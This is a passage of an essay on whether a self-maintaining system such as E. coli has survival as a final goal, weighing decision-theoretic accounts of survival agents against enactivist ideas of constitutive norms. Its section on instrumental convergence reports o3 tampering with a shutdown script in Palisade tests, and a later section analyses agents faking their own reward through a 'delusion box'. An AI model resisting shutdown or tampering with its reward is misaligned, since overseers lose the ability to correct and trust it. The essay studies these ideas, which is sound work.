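# Whether an agent that only maintains itself has survival as its final goal

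## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

A living cell takes in food and uses it to rebuild its own parts, and when that work stops, the cell soon falls apart. Some philosophers of biology hold that such a system is subject to a single norm, which is to keep going or cease to exist. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose between options, instead describes an agent as having goals and picking whatever serves them best. According to well-known arguments framed in those terms, agents with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The question is whether a system that only maintains itself has survival as its goal in this sense, so that those arguments apply to it directly.

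One example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has to keep its metabolism running. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP. Deng, Beahm and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Measuring and modeling energy and power consumption in living microbial cells* that a fast-growing *E. coli* cell uses up and replaces its whole stock of ATP a few times per second. The strain they modelled used about 6.4 million ATP molecules a second while growing, and still used about 0.2 million a second once the food had run out and growth had stopped.

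The other case is an imaginary foraging robot. It roams a field with charging points, and its programmer has it score 1 for every time step on which it still works. The robot chooses the actions it expects to bring the highest total score. Real robots are rarely built this way. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates a robot's goal from its operating conditions, which are the internal states it has to maintain to carry out its mission. A delivery robot needs charge in its battery, but its goal is to deliver things. The foraging robot's programmer has made an operating condition the whole mission. This makes the robot a survival agent, meaning an agent with an explicit utility function that rewards only its own continuation.

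The bacterium and the robot are superficially similar, since both move toward energy and away from damage. Do they have the same final goal?

### Goals and utility functions

A final goal, which many writers on AI call a "terminal goal", is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps it achieve something else. When the foraging robot drives to a charging point, reaching the charging point is an instrumental goal and working for more steps is the final one. A final goal doesn't have to be worth having, so counting grains of sand could be one.

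Decision theorists usually represent final goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard setup, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. The agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities.

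Suppose the foraging robot has enough charge for 10 more steps. If it stays where it is, it works for those 10 steps and stops, for a utility of 10. It could instead cross rough ground to a charging point. With probability 0.8 it arrives and works for 20 steps in all, and with probability 0.2 it tips into a ditch after 2. Crossing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4, so the robot crosses. It would cross whenever its chance of arriving was above 4/9, or about 44%.

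The arithmetic would be the same if the numbers stood for pebbles collected. Tarsney points out that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, because it constrains how an agent pursues its goals, not what they are. So decision theory allows survival to be a final goal, but this alone does not settle whether the bacterium has one. The robot has a represented objective, which is a goal encoded in the agent that it uses to compare and choose actions. It compares 16.4 with 10 in its memory, and the bacterium has no obvious counterpart to those two numbers.

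### Instrumental convergence

The arguments about self-protection go back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a system that pursues a goal and can modify itself has reason to study its own workings and improve them. But a careless modification could also change its goals, and everything it did afterwards would then be spoiled, as judged by its present goals. It therefore has reason to state its goals clearly, as a utility function, and then to guard that function against tampering.

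The argument ends with self-protection and the pursuit of resources, which Omohundro illustrated with a chess-playing robot in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly on the robot's own utility function, and a capable enough robot will try to prevent that. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he condensed this to the claim that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none when it is off, then it should try to stay on.

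The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and stated it more carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. The usual list of convergent goals, which the two authors largely share, is as follows.

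- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can act later to bring its goal about.
- Keeping one's goals: an agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if its future self still wants it.
- Self-improvement: better reasoning makes success more likely, whatever counts as success. Bostrom adds better technology as a separate item.
- Resources: space, time, matter and free energy are useful for almost anything.

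Philosophers have since disputed how widely the thesis applies, but researchers still use it to explain what AI systems do. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) applies it to tests that Palisade Research ran in 2025. Palisade gave language models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. When the instructions didn't mention allowing the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When they told it to allow the shutdown, it still tampered with the script in 7 of 100. Chin attributes this to the model's task, since it could not solve the remaining problems once shut down, rather than to a survival instinct.

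### An agent with no other goal

In each of these examples, the agent has something to do besides maintain itself. Bostrom derives self-preservation by starting with an agent whose final goal extends into the future. If the agent still exists then, it can often make the goal more likely to be achieved, so it has an instrumental reason to survive. This explains why a machine whose goal is chess would protect its own existence even if it placed no value on existing.

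If survival replaces chess as the goal, the foraging robot still has some instrumental reasoning to do, because it has to survive until noon in order to survive until evening. But the argument no longer explains why the robot protects itself at all. The robot does so because its programmer put survival into the utility function, so self-preservation is now a premise of the argument rather than its conclusion.

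Bostrom noted that some agents place final value on their own survival, and that humans often seem to. He mentioned them mainly as a contrast to agents without that value, which he argued would still care about surviving. His thesis covers a wide range of goals but allows exceptions, and survival could be an exception for some items on the list. For instance, it isn't obvious that the foraging robot has any reason to resist a technician who wants to rewrite its scoring rule but leave it running just as long. Anyone who expects an agent whose only goal is survival to protect that goal, or to accumulate resources without limit, needs an argument about that goal in particular.

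That much is true of the robot, whose final goal is clear. The bacterium is a harder case because the people who study systems like it mostly describe them in other terms.

### Self-maintenance, precariousness and constitutive norms

A self-maintaining system is one whose own activity produces the conditions of its continued existence. In *E. coli*, for example, the membrane holds the enzymes together, the enzymes extract energy from sugar, and the cell uses that energy to make more enzymes and more membrane. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life, traces the idea from mid-century cybernetics through autopoiesis, the theory that a living thing is a network of processes that produces itself. The paper settles on a looser definition, under which an agent has life-like autonomy if it acts so as to contribute to its own continued existence. The foraging robot meets this definition because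 it drives itself to the charger. It does not meet the stricter definition from autopoiesis, because its wheels and motors were made in a factory and nothing it does will remake them.

A system is precarious if its parts would run down without the activity of the whole. Biselli, Schink and Gerland (2020), in *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*, measured how precarious starved *E. coli* is. They grew cultures at different speeds, washed the cells, put them in a medium with no carbon source and counted how many remained viable over the following days. In one series of cultures, the numbers fell exponentially at rates from 0.25 to 0.59 per day, and the cells that had grown fastest died fastest. Exponential decline means a constant hazard, which is the chance of ceasing to exist in the next time step given survival so far, so a surviving cell had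 roughly a 22 to 45% chance of dying within the next day, depending on the culture. When the researchers gave one starved culture about a third of a femtomole of glycerol per living cell, the decline stopped for about a day and then resumed at its old rate.

Some living things are less precarious than this. Some other bacteria can turn into dormant spores that last for thousands of years. The foraging robot is more like a spore, because with a flat battery it stays more or less intact until somebody recharges it. Precariousness can also occur without chemistry. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide it into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a computer simulation. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*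 reports something similar in neural cellular automata, simulated grids of cells that grow a shape and then hold it. When the experimenters suppressed the small updates that continue even in an undamaged shape, the shape recovered less well from damage, so those updates were part of its upkeep.

A constitutive norm is a standard that a system is subject to because of what it is, so that failing it means ceasing to be that system. For *E. coli*, a leaking membrane is a change for the worse by a standard that nobody chose for the cell. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces normativity in this sense to an agent's need to maintain its own organisation rather than to an external standard, and on this ground denies that large language models have standards of success of their own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) draws a related contrast between living systems and a machine whose designer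 assigns its goal, but it also calls the cell's tendency to restore the conditions it needs "goal-directedness". The use of the word "goal" is therefore agreed on, and the dispute is over whether it means here what decision theorists mean by it.

The foraging robot is an awkward test for the distinction because it too fails by its own standard when it stops working. But the robot's standard can be replaced. The programmer could swap its scoring rule for one that counts pebbles, and the same robot would keep working. The bacterium's standard can't be replaced this way, because an *E. coli* cell that stopped metabolizing and did something else would soon no longer be a cell.

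### Three views and four disagreements

One view is that persistence is a final goal like any other, so the bacterium and the robot both pursue survival for its own sake, and the arguments about instrumental goals apply to both. A second view is that self-maintenance differs in kind from a goal, because the bacterium is subject to a constitutive norm, whereas the robot pursues an objective that somebody gave it. A third, deflationary view is that persistence only describes what lasts. Bacteria that failed to maintain themselves did not survive, and we can explain why the others did without assuming that anything had a goal.

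The views part on four points.

1. Whether behaving as if one maximises survival is enough to have survival as a goal. The robot computes which action will keep it working longest, while the bacterium at most acts as though it had.
2. Whether a norm of persistence fixes a single utility function. "Keep going" does not settle whether 10 certain steps are better than a gamble on 20. Had the programmer scored the robot only on whether it still worked at step 10, it would have stayed put in the example above, with a certain 1 against an expected 0.8.
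3. Which instrumental drives follow from a survival goal, given that the usual derivations assume some further goal for survival to serve.
4. Whether the difference between a norm and a goal lasts once a self-maintaining agent can plan. A system that foresaw its own starvation and compared ways of avoiding it would be precarious like the bacterium, and it would also be choosing between futures as the robot does.

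## The view that persistence is a final goal like any other

On the first view, an agent might rank outcomes by survival just as it might rank them by pebbles or games of chess. The argument for this view is that decision theory doesn't restrict what an agent prefers or how it came to prefer it, and that "continue to exist" is easy to write as a utility function. Anyone who accepts both points but denies that the bacterium has survival as its goal must explain what else a goal requires.

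### Preferences and their origins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside which desires are appropriate and requires only that preferences fit together. An agent's ranking must be complete, so that of any two options it ranks one at least as high as the other. It must also be transitive, so that if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A. If there are finitely many options, every ranking with these two properties has a utility function that represents it. A ranking of histories by the number of steps survived has both properties, because the ordering of whole numbers does. Choices between gambles need further axioms, but an agent that maximises the average number of steps survived satisfies those too.

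Expected utility theory doesn't judge ends, so it is at best incomplete for people who think some ends are irrational in themselves, as Thoma points out in *Decision Theory*. It also has no rule about where preferences must come from. Such a rule would be awkward, because human preferences would be among the first it excluded. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, calls them "just a trick of nature" that makes people behave in ways natural selection favours. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares nature to an employer that can either prescribe an employee's actions or supply utilities and let the employee choose. Neither economist concludes that human preferences aren't real preferences. A defender of the view can therefore say that it doesn't matter whether a preference for survival came from natural selection or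 from a programmer.

This view can be disputed, depending on what counts as a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains an agent's choices, while economists often take it to be only the pattern in those choices. The robot probably has a preference under either definition, but the bacterium has one only under something like the economists' definition.

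### Survival as a utility function

Ring and Orseau (2011) defined the survival goal precisely in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what the best possible agent with a given goal would do.

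At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*. The history *h* is the record of everything so far. Three things then fix what the agent does: a utility function *u*, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1; a horizon function *w*, which weights future steps; and its beliefs *ρ* about what it will observe. Two equations combine them:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over all possible observations o

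v(h) = w · u(h) + the highest v(ha) over all available actions a

The first equation gives the value of taking action *a* after history *h*, which is the probability-weighted average value of the histories that could result. The second gives the value of a history, which is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best action from there. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation covers every possible future until the utility weights reach zero. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

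The foraging robot fits this scheme. If *u* is 1 whenever it still works, and *w* is 1 for the next 20 steps and 0 after that, the equations reproduce the robot's comparison of 16.4 with 10.

In the standard set-up, though, the agent is separate from its environment, so nothing that happens there can harm it. Orseau and Ring had already let the environment read the agent's code in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), and in the survival paper they let it write the code as well. Each observation includes the code that will choose the agent's next action, and each action includes a proposal for that code. The environment can accept the proposal or install different code.

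The second equation has to change because the agent can no longer assume that it will choose the best action later, when different code may be choosing. So Ring and Orseau replaced "the highest v(ha)" with the value of whatever action the code in place at that time would take. The agent still scores those futures with its present utility function. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents whose value function both accounts for what the future code would do and scores the results with the present utility function.

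The survival agent's utility at a step is 1 if its code is still the original code, and 0 otherwise. Its horizon weight is 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead, so it maximises the expected number of those steps on which its code is intact.

Here, surviving means keeping the same code. A designer who scored something else, such as keeping a body working, would have built a different agent. Ring and Orseau's agent would count as dead if a technician rewrote its scoring rule, whereas the foraging robot had no obvious reason to resist such a change. Most agents have only an instrumental reason to keep their goals, but this agent's final goal is to preserve the code that contains its goal.

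### An agent that stops exploring

Having written the goal down, Ring and Orseau first show that the agent stops exploring in some environments. In their example, the agent has two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent alone, and action 0 deletes its code for one step and restores it on the next. An agent that scores 1 for each intact step misses a point every time it takes action 0. Once it has enough evidence of this, it never takes action 0 again.

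Suppose the agent will lose one step on its next try if the environment still punishes it, and gain five steps if the environment has changed. Trying again is worthwhile as long as the agent assigns a probability below 5/6 to continued punishment. Each deletion raises that probability. When it passes 5/6, the agent stops trying, and so stops receiving the evidence that could lower the probability. It will then not find out whether the environment has become harmless or now holds something that would help it survive.

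Ring and Orseau took the method of this argument from an earlier proof about AIXI, which maximises reward. The same kind of agent therefore gets stuck through premature caution whether it pursues reward or survival, which fits the first view fairly well.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations. They proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is, because the only evidence it gets is that it has survived. It can still assign a high probability of death to actions it doesn't take.

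### When a reward-maximiser behaves like a survival agent

The second result concerns a reinforcement-learning agent, whose goal is instead to maximise its total reward. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Ring and Orseau gave it access to a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. A real agent might do this by reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

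They argued that the agent will use the box to set its reward to 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), which allows for a perfect reward in worlds with no box. The first value is larger once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds two-thirds.

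An agent in this position has a perfect reward for as long as it keeps control of the box. All it can lose is the code that controls it. Ring and Orseau argued that the optimal agent of this kind is then equivalent to the optimal survival agent, under these conditions:

- The agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0.
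- The agent can fake its reward and still receive all the information that the environment sends, including the true reward.
- Both agents already know the true environment, so neither has to learn.
- Both have the same horizon.

The argument is brief. While the original code is in place, the agent sets its reward to 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the code is the original, and that is the survival agent's utility function. (The survival agent has no use for the fake reward itself. The two agents coincide in what they do to protect their code.)

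This argument covers a special case, and Ring and Orseau present it that way, calling their results "statements" with "arguments" throughout rather than theorems with proofs. They think the case has a wider meaning and consider it reasonable to assume that agents that have to learn will end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove this. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) pointed out that their arguments about the delusion box are written formally but are not complete proofs. He also proposed avoiding the box by making an agent's utility depend on the state of the world according to its learned model, and not directly on its observations, so that it gains nothing by faking them. Hibbard showed this in two examples but did not prove it for a broad class of agents. Where it holds, seeking reward no longer leads the agent to seek survival by way of the delusion box.

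Ring and Orseau themselves found an exception in the knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility depends on how much it learns about its environment. Survival is purely instrumental for this agent. It has to stay intact to learn, but staying intact isn't enough, because faked observations teach it nothing.

The equivalence gives the first view only limited support. It shows that a survival goal and a reward goal fit the same equations and can lead to the same behaviour, but the reward-maximiser's final goal is still reward. It protects its code as a means to reward, just as Omohundro's chess robot stays switched on as a means to playing chess. The two agents match only because the box has left the reward-maximiser with no other problem to solve.

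Without the box, a reward-maximiser and a survival agent can choose differently. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with a safe action that earns 1 and a dangerous action that earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything. Rewards count for half as much with each step. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the danger is worth 2/3, so a reward-maximiser choosing between these two policies plays safe, as a survival agent would. If the dangerous action earned 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the reward-maximiser would take the risk. A survival agent, which scores 1 for each step in which it is still going, would still play safe, because it would value safety at 1 and danger at 1/3 however large the reward was.

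### The number for being dead

A survival goal also has to include a utility for not existing. Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to pursue any continuous utility function over histories, including discounted counts of steps survived. AIXI's hypotheses sometimes predict only the beginning of a history. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing predictions generally correspond to a chance of death, but anyone who interprets them that way has to assign a utility to histories that end.

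If nobody deliberately chooses a value for death, it is worth 0 by default, because a dead agent collects no more reward. Martin and colleagues showed how this affects an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available, because 0 is better than a negative total.

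This is surprising because adding the same amount to every utility normally changes nothing. Scoring the foraging robot 0 for each working step and −1 for each step after it stops expresses the same preference as scoring it 1 and 0. But if the programmer scores each working step −1 and forgets to score the steps after it stops, those steps count as 0 and the robot would head for the ditch. A preference for existing is a comparison with not existing, so both need a value.

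Martin and colleagues also concluded that an agent can deal effectively with death without representing it explicitly, since their agent behaves as though death had a value of 0 but stores no such value. A bacterium presumably has no representation of death, and this result suggests that this doesn't disqualify it from having survival as a final goal. The result gives the first view only limited support, because the agents in the proof do calculate the values of their options.

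### From self-preservation to expected utility

The arguments so far fit survival into expected utility theory. *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1986) instead starts from self-preservation and, according to both Robson and Sinn, derives expected utility theory from it. In Robson's account of the model, an individual accumulates wealth over several periods, chooses a gamble in each period, and dies if its wealth falls to zero or below. It chooses gambles to maximise its probability of being alive at the end. Sinn summarises the assumption slightly differently, as a goal of maximising life expectancy together with a principle of self-preservation.

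For example, suppose an animal must take one last gamble, in which it gains or loses 2 units of food with equal chances. If it enters with 1 or 2 units, it survives with probability 1/2. If it enters with 3 or more, it survives for certain. In the period before, it can either keep the 2 units it has or take a risk that leaves it with 3 units with probability 0.6 and dead with probability 0.4. Its chance of surviving both periods is 0.5 if it keeps its food and 0.6 if it takes the risk. It should take the risk, even though this leaves it with less food on average (1.8 units instead of 2).

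In this calculation, 1/2 and 1 work as utilities for amounts of food. The animal weights them by their probabilities and adds them up, as expected utility theory requires, but nobody assumed that it values food this way. The utilities follow from the goal of surviving, and they combine this way because the overall chance of survival is the probability-weighted sum of the chances of survival after each result. As Robson puts it, the individual's evaluation of gambles inherits its linearity in probabilities from the survival probability it maximises.

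For the first view, this connection is stronger than the one in Ring and Orseau. Expected utility theory permits survival as a goal, and one can also derive the theory's main rule from that goal. Food then gets its value from survival, as an instrumental goal should. But the model assumes that the individual maximises its chance of survival, so it can't show that a bacterium does.

The view's defender also can't fill the gap by saying that natural selection must have produced such a goal. Robson treats expected offspring as a more fundamental criterion than survival, and he retells an example in which an individual's chance of survival doesn't determine whether its type lasts. Winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. In the extreme version, white animals survive only snowy winters and dark animals survive only clear ones. Each animal of a third type turns white or stays dark with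 equal probability. Every individual of every type has a 1/2 chance of surviving the next winter, so an animal that cared only about its own survival would be indifferent between the types. But the all-white and all-dark lines eventually die out, while about half of a large population of the third type survives every winter. The defender therefore needs evidence of a survival goal from what the organism does, not just from the fact that it evolved.

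### One goal, two mechanisms

On the first view, the bacterium and the robot differ in mechanism but not in goal. Robson illustrates how this could be with an animal that will meet 100 kinds of food, two at a time. The animal could have a separate built-in response for every pair, which would take 4,950 responses. Or it could store one utility for each food and pick the higher, which would take 100 numbers and some machinery to compare them. It would make the same choices either way. On the first view, the bacterium is roughly like the animal with built-in responses, and the robot is like the one with stored utilities. The second design needs fewer resources when there are many options, but it does not give the animal a different goal.

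Thoma gives this some support by distinguishing between using expected utility theory to guide an agent's deliberation and using it to judge the agent's actions. When the theory is used to judge actions, an action can count as rational even if the agent never calculated an expected utility. By that standard, calculating the figures of 16.4 and 10 is one way for the robot to reach a choice, and the choice could have been just as good without them.

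If this view is right, the arguments about instrumental goals apply directly to the bacterium. It would have survival as its goal, and would fail to protect itself as a cleverer agent with that goal would only because it can't work out how. Anyone who holds this view must also explain why the bacterium's goal is survival in particular, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

The first reply to the view is that someone gave the survival agent its goal, whereas no one gave the bacterium one. Ring and Orseau wrote the agent's utility function into its original code. If they had written a different function, the same equations would have described an agent that sought knowledge. As an objection about where the goal came from, this reply is weak, because natural selection gave people their preferences and decision theorists accept those without asking how they arose.

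The reply is stronger as a point about how the two systems work. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's code sits inside the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. The agent's actions don't keep that device running, and nothing in the environment can break it. If the environment deletes the code for one step and then restores it, the agent loses one point and continues. An *E. coli* cell has no such device. Its supposed pursuit of survival is the same activity that makes and repairs it, so it has no separate goal that anyone could have given it.

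## The view that self-maintenance differs in kind from a goal

On the second view, an *E. coli* cell differs from the foraging robot because its existence consists in the activity that repairs it. Defenders of this view argue that having a constitutive norm to keep going isn't the same as ranking survival above other outcomes.

Spinoza gave an early version of the idea in the *Ethics* (1677), where he wrote that each thing strives to persevere in its being, and that this striving is nothing but the thing's own essence. He meant this to cover everything, including stones, and he denied that nature acts for the sake of ends. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas applied a similar idea only to organisms. A stone lasts as long as nothing breaks it up, but an organism lasts only by constantly replacing its own material. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following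 in Autonomous Agency*, quote Jonas's conclusion that "to be" is an organism's "intrinsic goal". Members of this tradition have disagreed about the word "goal" since.

### Autopoiesis and adaptivity

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis in the early 1970s. García-Valdecasas (2021) explains in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that they consider a system autopoietic if its processes depend on one another, form a unit, and determine which interactions it can have with its environment.

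Maturana and Varela also distinguished a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations between processes that makes the system the kind of system it is. The structure is the particular material in which those relations hold at a given moment. An *E. coli* cell that replaces an old protein changes its structure but keeps its organisation. Maturana and Varela held that an autopoietic system subordinates all its changes to keeping its organisation.

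Maturana and Varela did not regard self-maintenance as a goal. They called living systems "purposeless" and held that purposes belong to an observer's description of a system. Varela later changed his mind. In an article published in 2002, after his death, he and Andreas Weber wrote that life has an "intrinsic teleology", meaning a purposiveness of its own.

Autopoiesis gives only an all-or-nothing norm: a cell either maintains its organisation or doesn't, so one about to collapse counts the same as a healthy one. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) therefore added a further capacity, adaptivity, which he defined using a system's viability region, the set of states from which it can continue to exist. When an adaptive system nears the edge of that region, it can distinguish tendencies that carry it toward the edge from those that carry it away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. A cell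 that began searching for sugar as its reserves fell would be adaptive, while one that did nothing until it collapsed could still be autopoietic.

### Closure of constraints

The original theory of autopoiesis also included little about energy. Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and Maël Montévil added this with the idea of closure of constraints. A constraint channels a flow of matter or energy without being used up in the process. The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint because it directs expanding steam against a piston. An enzyme is also a constraint because it steers a chemical reaction and is still there afterwards.

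Closure exists when each constraint in a set depends on others in the set for its repair or replacement, so that the constraints can last only together. A steam engine lacks closure because its constraints do not make one another. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, explains why closure is hard to achieve. Building a membrane absorbs energy, so it has to happen alongside a reaction that releases energy, at the right rate and the right time. The enzymes that speed up the energy-releasing reaction exist only because earlier building work produced them. Organisms can't form all at once, as tornadoes can in the right weather, because too many of these couplings have to be in place together.

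The arrangement provides some stability without a separate controller. When a cell's metabolism speeds up, the pressure inside rises, which can make the membrane more permeable. Waste then leaves faster and the pressure falls again.

Nave adds that organisms use themselves as fuel. A starving animal breaks down its energy stores and then its own muscle, and uses what they yield to repair the rest of its body. A steam engine's metal also slowly releases energy as it rusts, but the engine cannot use that energy to rebuild itself.

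### A simulated metabolism

Barandiaran and Egbert built a simulation to show how a system could set a norm for itself and then follow it or fail to. They thought earlier models had each dealt with only half of this. In some, the modeller fixed the limits of survival by hand and studied how an agent stayed within them. In others, the limits arose from the chemistry, but the system had no behaviour.

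Their metabolism has two quantities. A is the concentration of the chemicals that make up the metabolism, all lumped together, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A combine with one unit of F to make three units of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the equation is:

rate of change of A = 0.5 · F · A² − 0.075 · A³ − A

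The first term is growth, the second is the backward reaction and the third is decay. They first held F fixed at different levels between 0 and 2. When F is below about 1.1, the metabolism dies out however much A it starts with. Above that level, the outcome depends on the starting amount of A. At F = 1.4, a metabolism that starts with A above about 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts with less dies out. This threshold follows from the reaction rates and was not set by hand.

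A cell with A at 1.5 where F is 1.4 is alive but shrinking. According to the equation, F would have to rise above about 1.56 before the cell could grow again. Barandiaran and Egbert call a state like this precarious, using the word more narrowly than it was used earlier. They call a state terminal if the cell is still alive but food could not reach it fast enough to save it, for example because its membrane limits how quickly food can enter.

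For every precarious state, they then calculated the smallest steady increase in food that would rescue the cell in time. They call the resulting map the normative field. The required increase is large when A and F are both low, and small when the cell has plenty of A left to live on. This makes Di Paolo's idea quantitative, because the required increase measures how much trouble the cell is in.

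Barandiaran and Egbert let the cell move only after this. They put it in a landscape with a central peak of food and modelled its swimming on that of *E. coli*. The cell measured the food level with some error, swimming straight while its measurements indicated a rise and turning in a random direction when they indicated a fall. In the three runs they describe, the cells started at different distances from the peak. One cell died, although it was heading toward food by the end. The other two survived, including one that twice moved in the wrong direction.

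In a simpler version, the cell always moved directly up the gradient. This saved it in many starting states where a motionless cell would have died, but not in all of them. Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following as behaviour whose effects correlate positively with the normative field, so a cell can follow the norm perfectly and still die.

### A norm that nothing represents

The simulation supports the claim that a norm can exist before anything represents it. Barandiaran and Egbert emphasise that nothing in the cell's current state specifies the norm and that the norm has no causal effect on the cell. The norm consists of facts about what would happen to the cell in various conditions and about what would have to change for it to live.

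Someone who holds the first view could reply that goals don't need representing either, if a preference is only a pattern in an agent's choices. But a norm of persistence and a preference can differ even on this undemanding definition, which economists use. The simulated metabolism had a norm while it still had no means of moving, so it made no choices and had no preference. Barandiaran and Egbert could also have programmed the cell to swim away from food. Its choices would then have shown a preference for less food, although it would still have needed more to meet the norm.

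This leaves open whether a real *E. coli* cell, which does swim toward food, has a goal as well as a norm. The swimming of Barandiaran and Egbert's cell responds to F and not to A, so the cell would swim the same way whether it was thriving or dying. They describe such a system as following its norm blindly and doubt whether it is fully an agent. They suggest making the swimming depend on A as well, and cite experiments in which many species of bacteria adjust their movement to their metabolic state.

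The simulation also has a weakness as evidence for a norm. At F = 1.4 the equation has two stable outcomes, 7.57 and 0, and nothing in the mathematics makes 7.57 better than 0. Barandiaran and Egbert need a further argument to call one of them a failure.

### Existing as a condition for acting

They take that argument from Kant, who looked for the source of norms in the conditions that make something possible. In their example, communication would be impossible if everyone lied all the time, so truthfulness is a norm of communication. Similarly, when A reaches 0, no cell remains that could be doing well or badly. The two outcomes are unequal because only one includes a system to which norms could apply.

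Nave strengthens the point by comparing a cell with a steam engine. The engine can stand idle in a museum for a century and remain an engine, but a cell can't, so it has repair work to do for as long as it exists. Nave describes this requirement as a norm and not a law of nature because a cell can fail to meet it, whereas a planet can't fail to follow its orbit.

Persistence does seem to have a special status, since even an organism that cared only about collecting pebbles would have to keep itself going. But persistence could still be one of the outcomes an agent ranks. People rank futures in which they are dead when they write a will, and they usually rank their own survival too. Similarly, communication depends on truthfulness, but only some speakers value honesty for its own sake. The fact that an activity depends on something therefore doesn't show whether anyone engaged in the activity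 has it as a final goal.

García-Valdecasas raises a different difficulty, drawing on the philosopher Peter Hacker. The fact that one process makes another possible doesn't by itself show that the first exists for the sake of the second. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but causing heart attacks isn't what hearts are for. Defenders of closure can deal with this example because they count as functions only effects that help maintain the system. Circulating blood helps maintain the body, and so the heart, but a heart attack doesn't. They have more trouble with the general point. The fact that a cell must repair itself to remain a cell doesn't show that remaining a cell is good for it.

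### A target that changes

Ring and Orseau's survival agent has a fixed target, its original code. Nave argues that an organism has no such target, because it replaces its molecules and, over time, can replace its organisation too. Her example is an ancestor of modern *E. coli* that acquired genes for digesting lactose. Dormant genes can change without immediately harming a cell, because the cell doesn't yet rely on them. Once these genes became active, the cell could live on lactose, which changed what was good for it.

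Nave makes the same point with ethanol. An ordinary *E. coli* cell can't live in a strong ethanol solution, so avoiding one is a norm for that cell. If engineers gave the cell genes that let it live on ethanol, the norm would no longer apply. On Nave's account, the only norm that can't change is that self-production must continue in some form.

Nave departs here from Maturana and Varela, who held that a living system always keeps the same organisation. If they are right, the system has a fixed target and the argument from change fails. Nave's version avoids this problem, but it still doesn't separate a norm from a goal, because a utility function can score whole histories. The foraging robot's programmer could write one that assigns 1 to every step at which there is a working robot linked to the present one by an unbroken series of self-repairs. The robot's parts and program could then change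 completely without its goal changing.

Nave holds that no equation could fix beforehand how living things develop, so she might reply that nobody could list the possible histories in advance. But a rule can apply to cases that its author never foresaw. The reply is stronger in cases that the rule doesn't settle, such as when an *E. coli* cell divides. Self-production continues without a break in both daughter cells, and a requirement that it continue "in some form" doesn't determine whether the original cell has survived once, twice or not at all.

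### Whose stake it is

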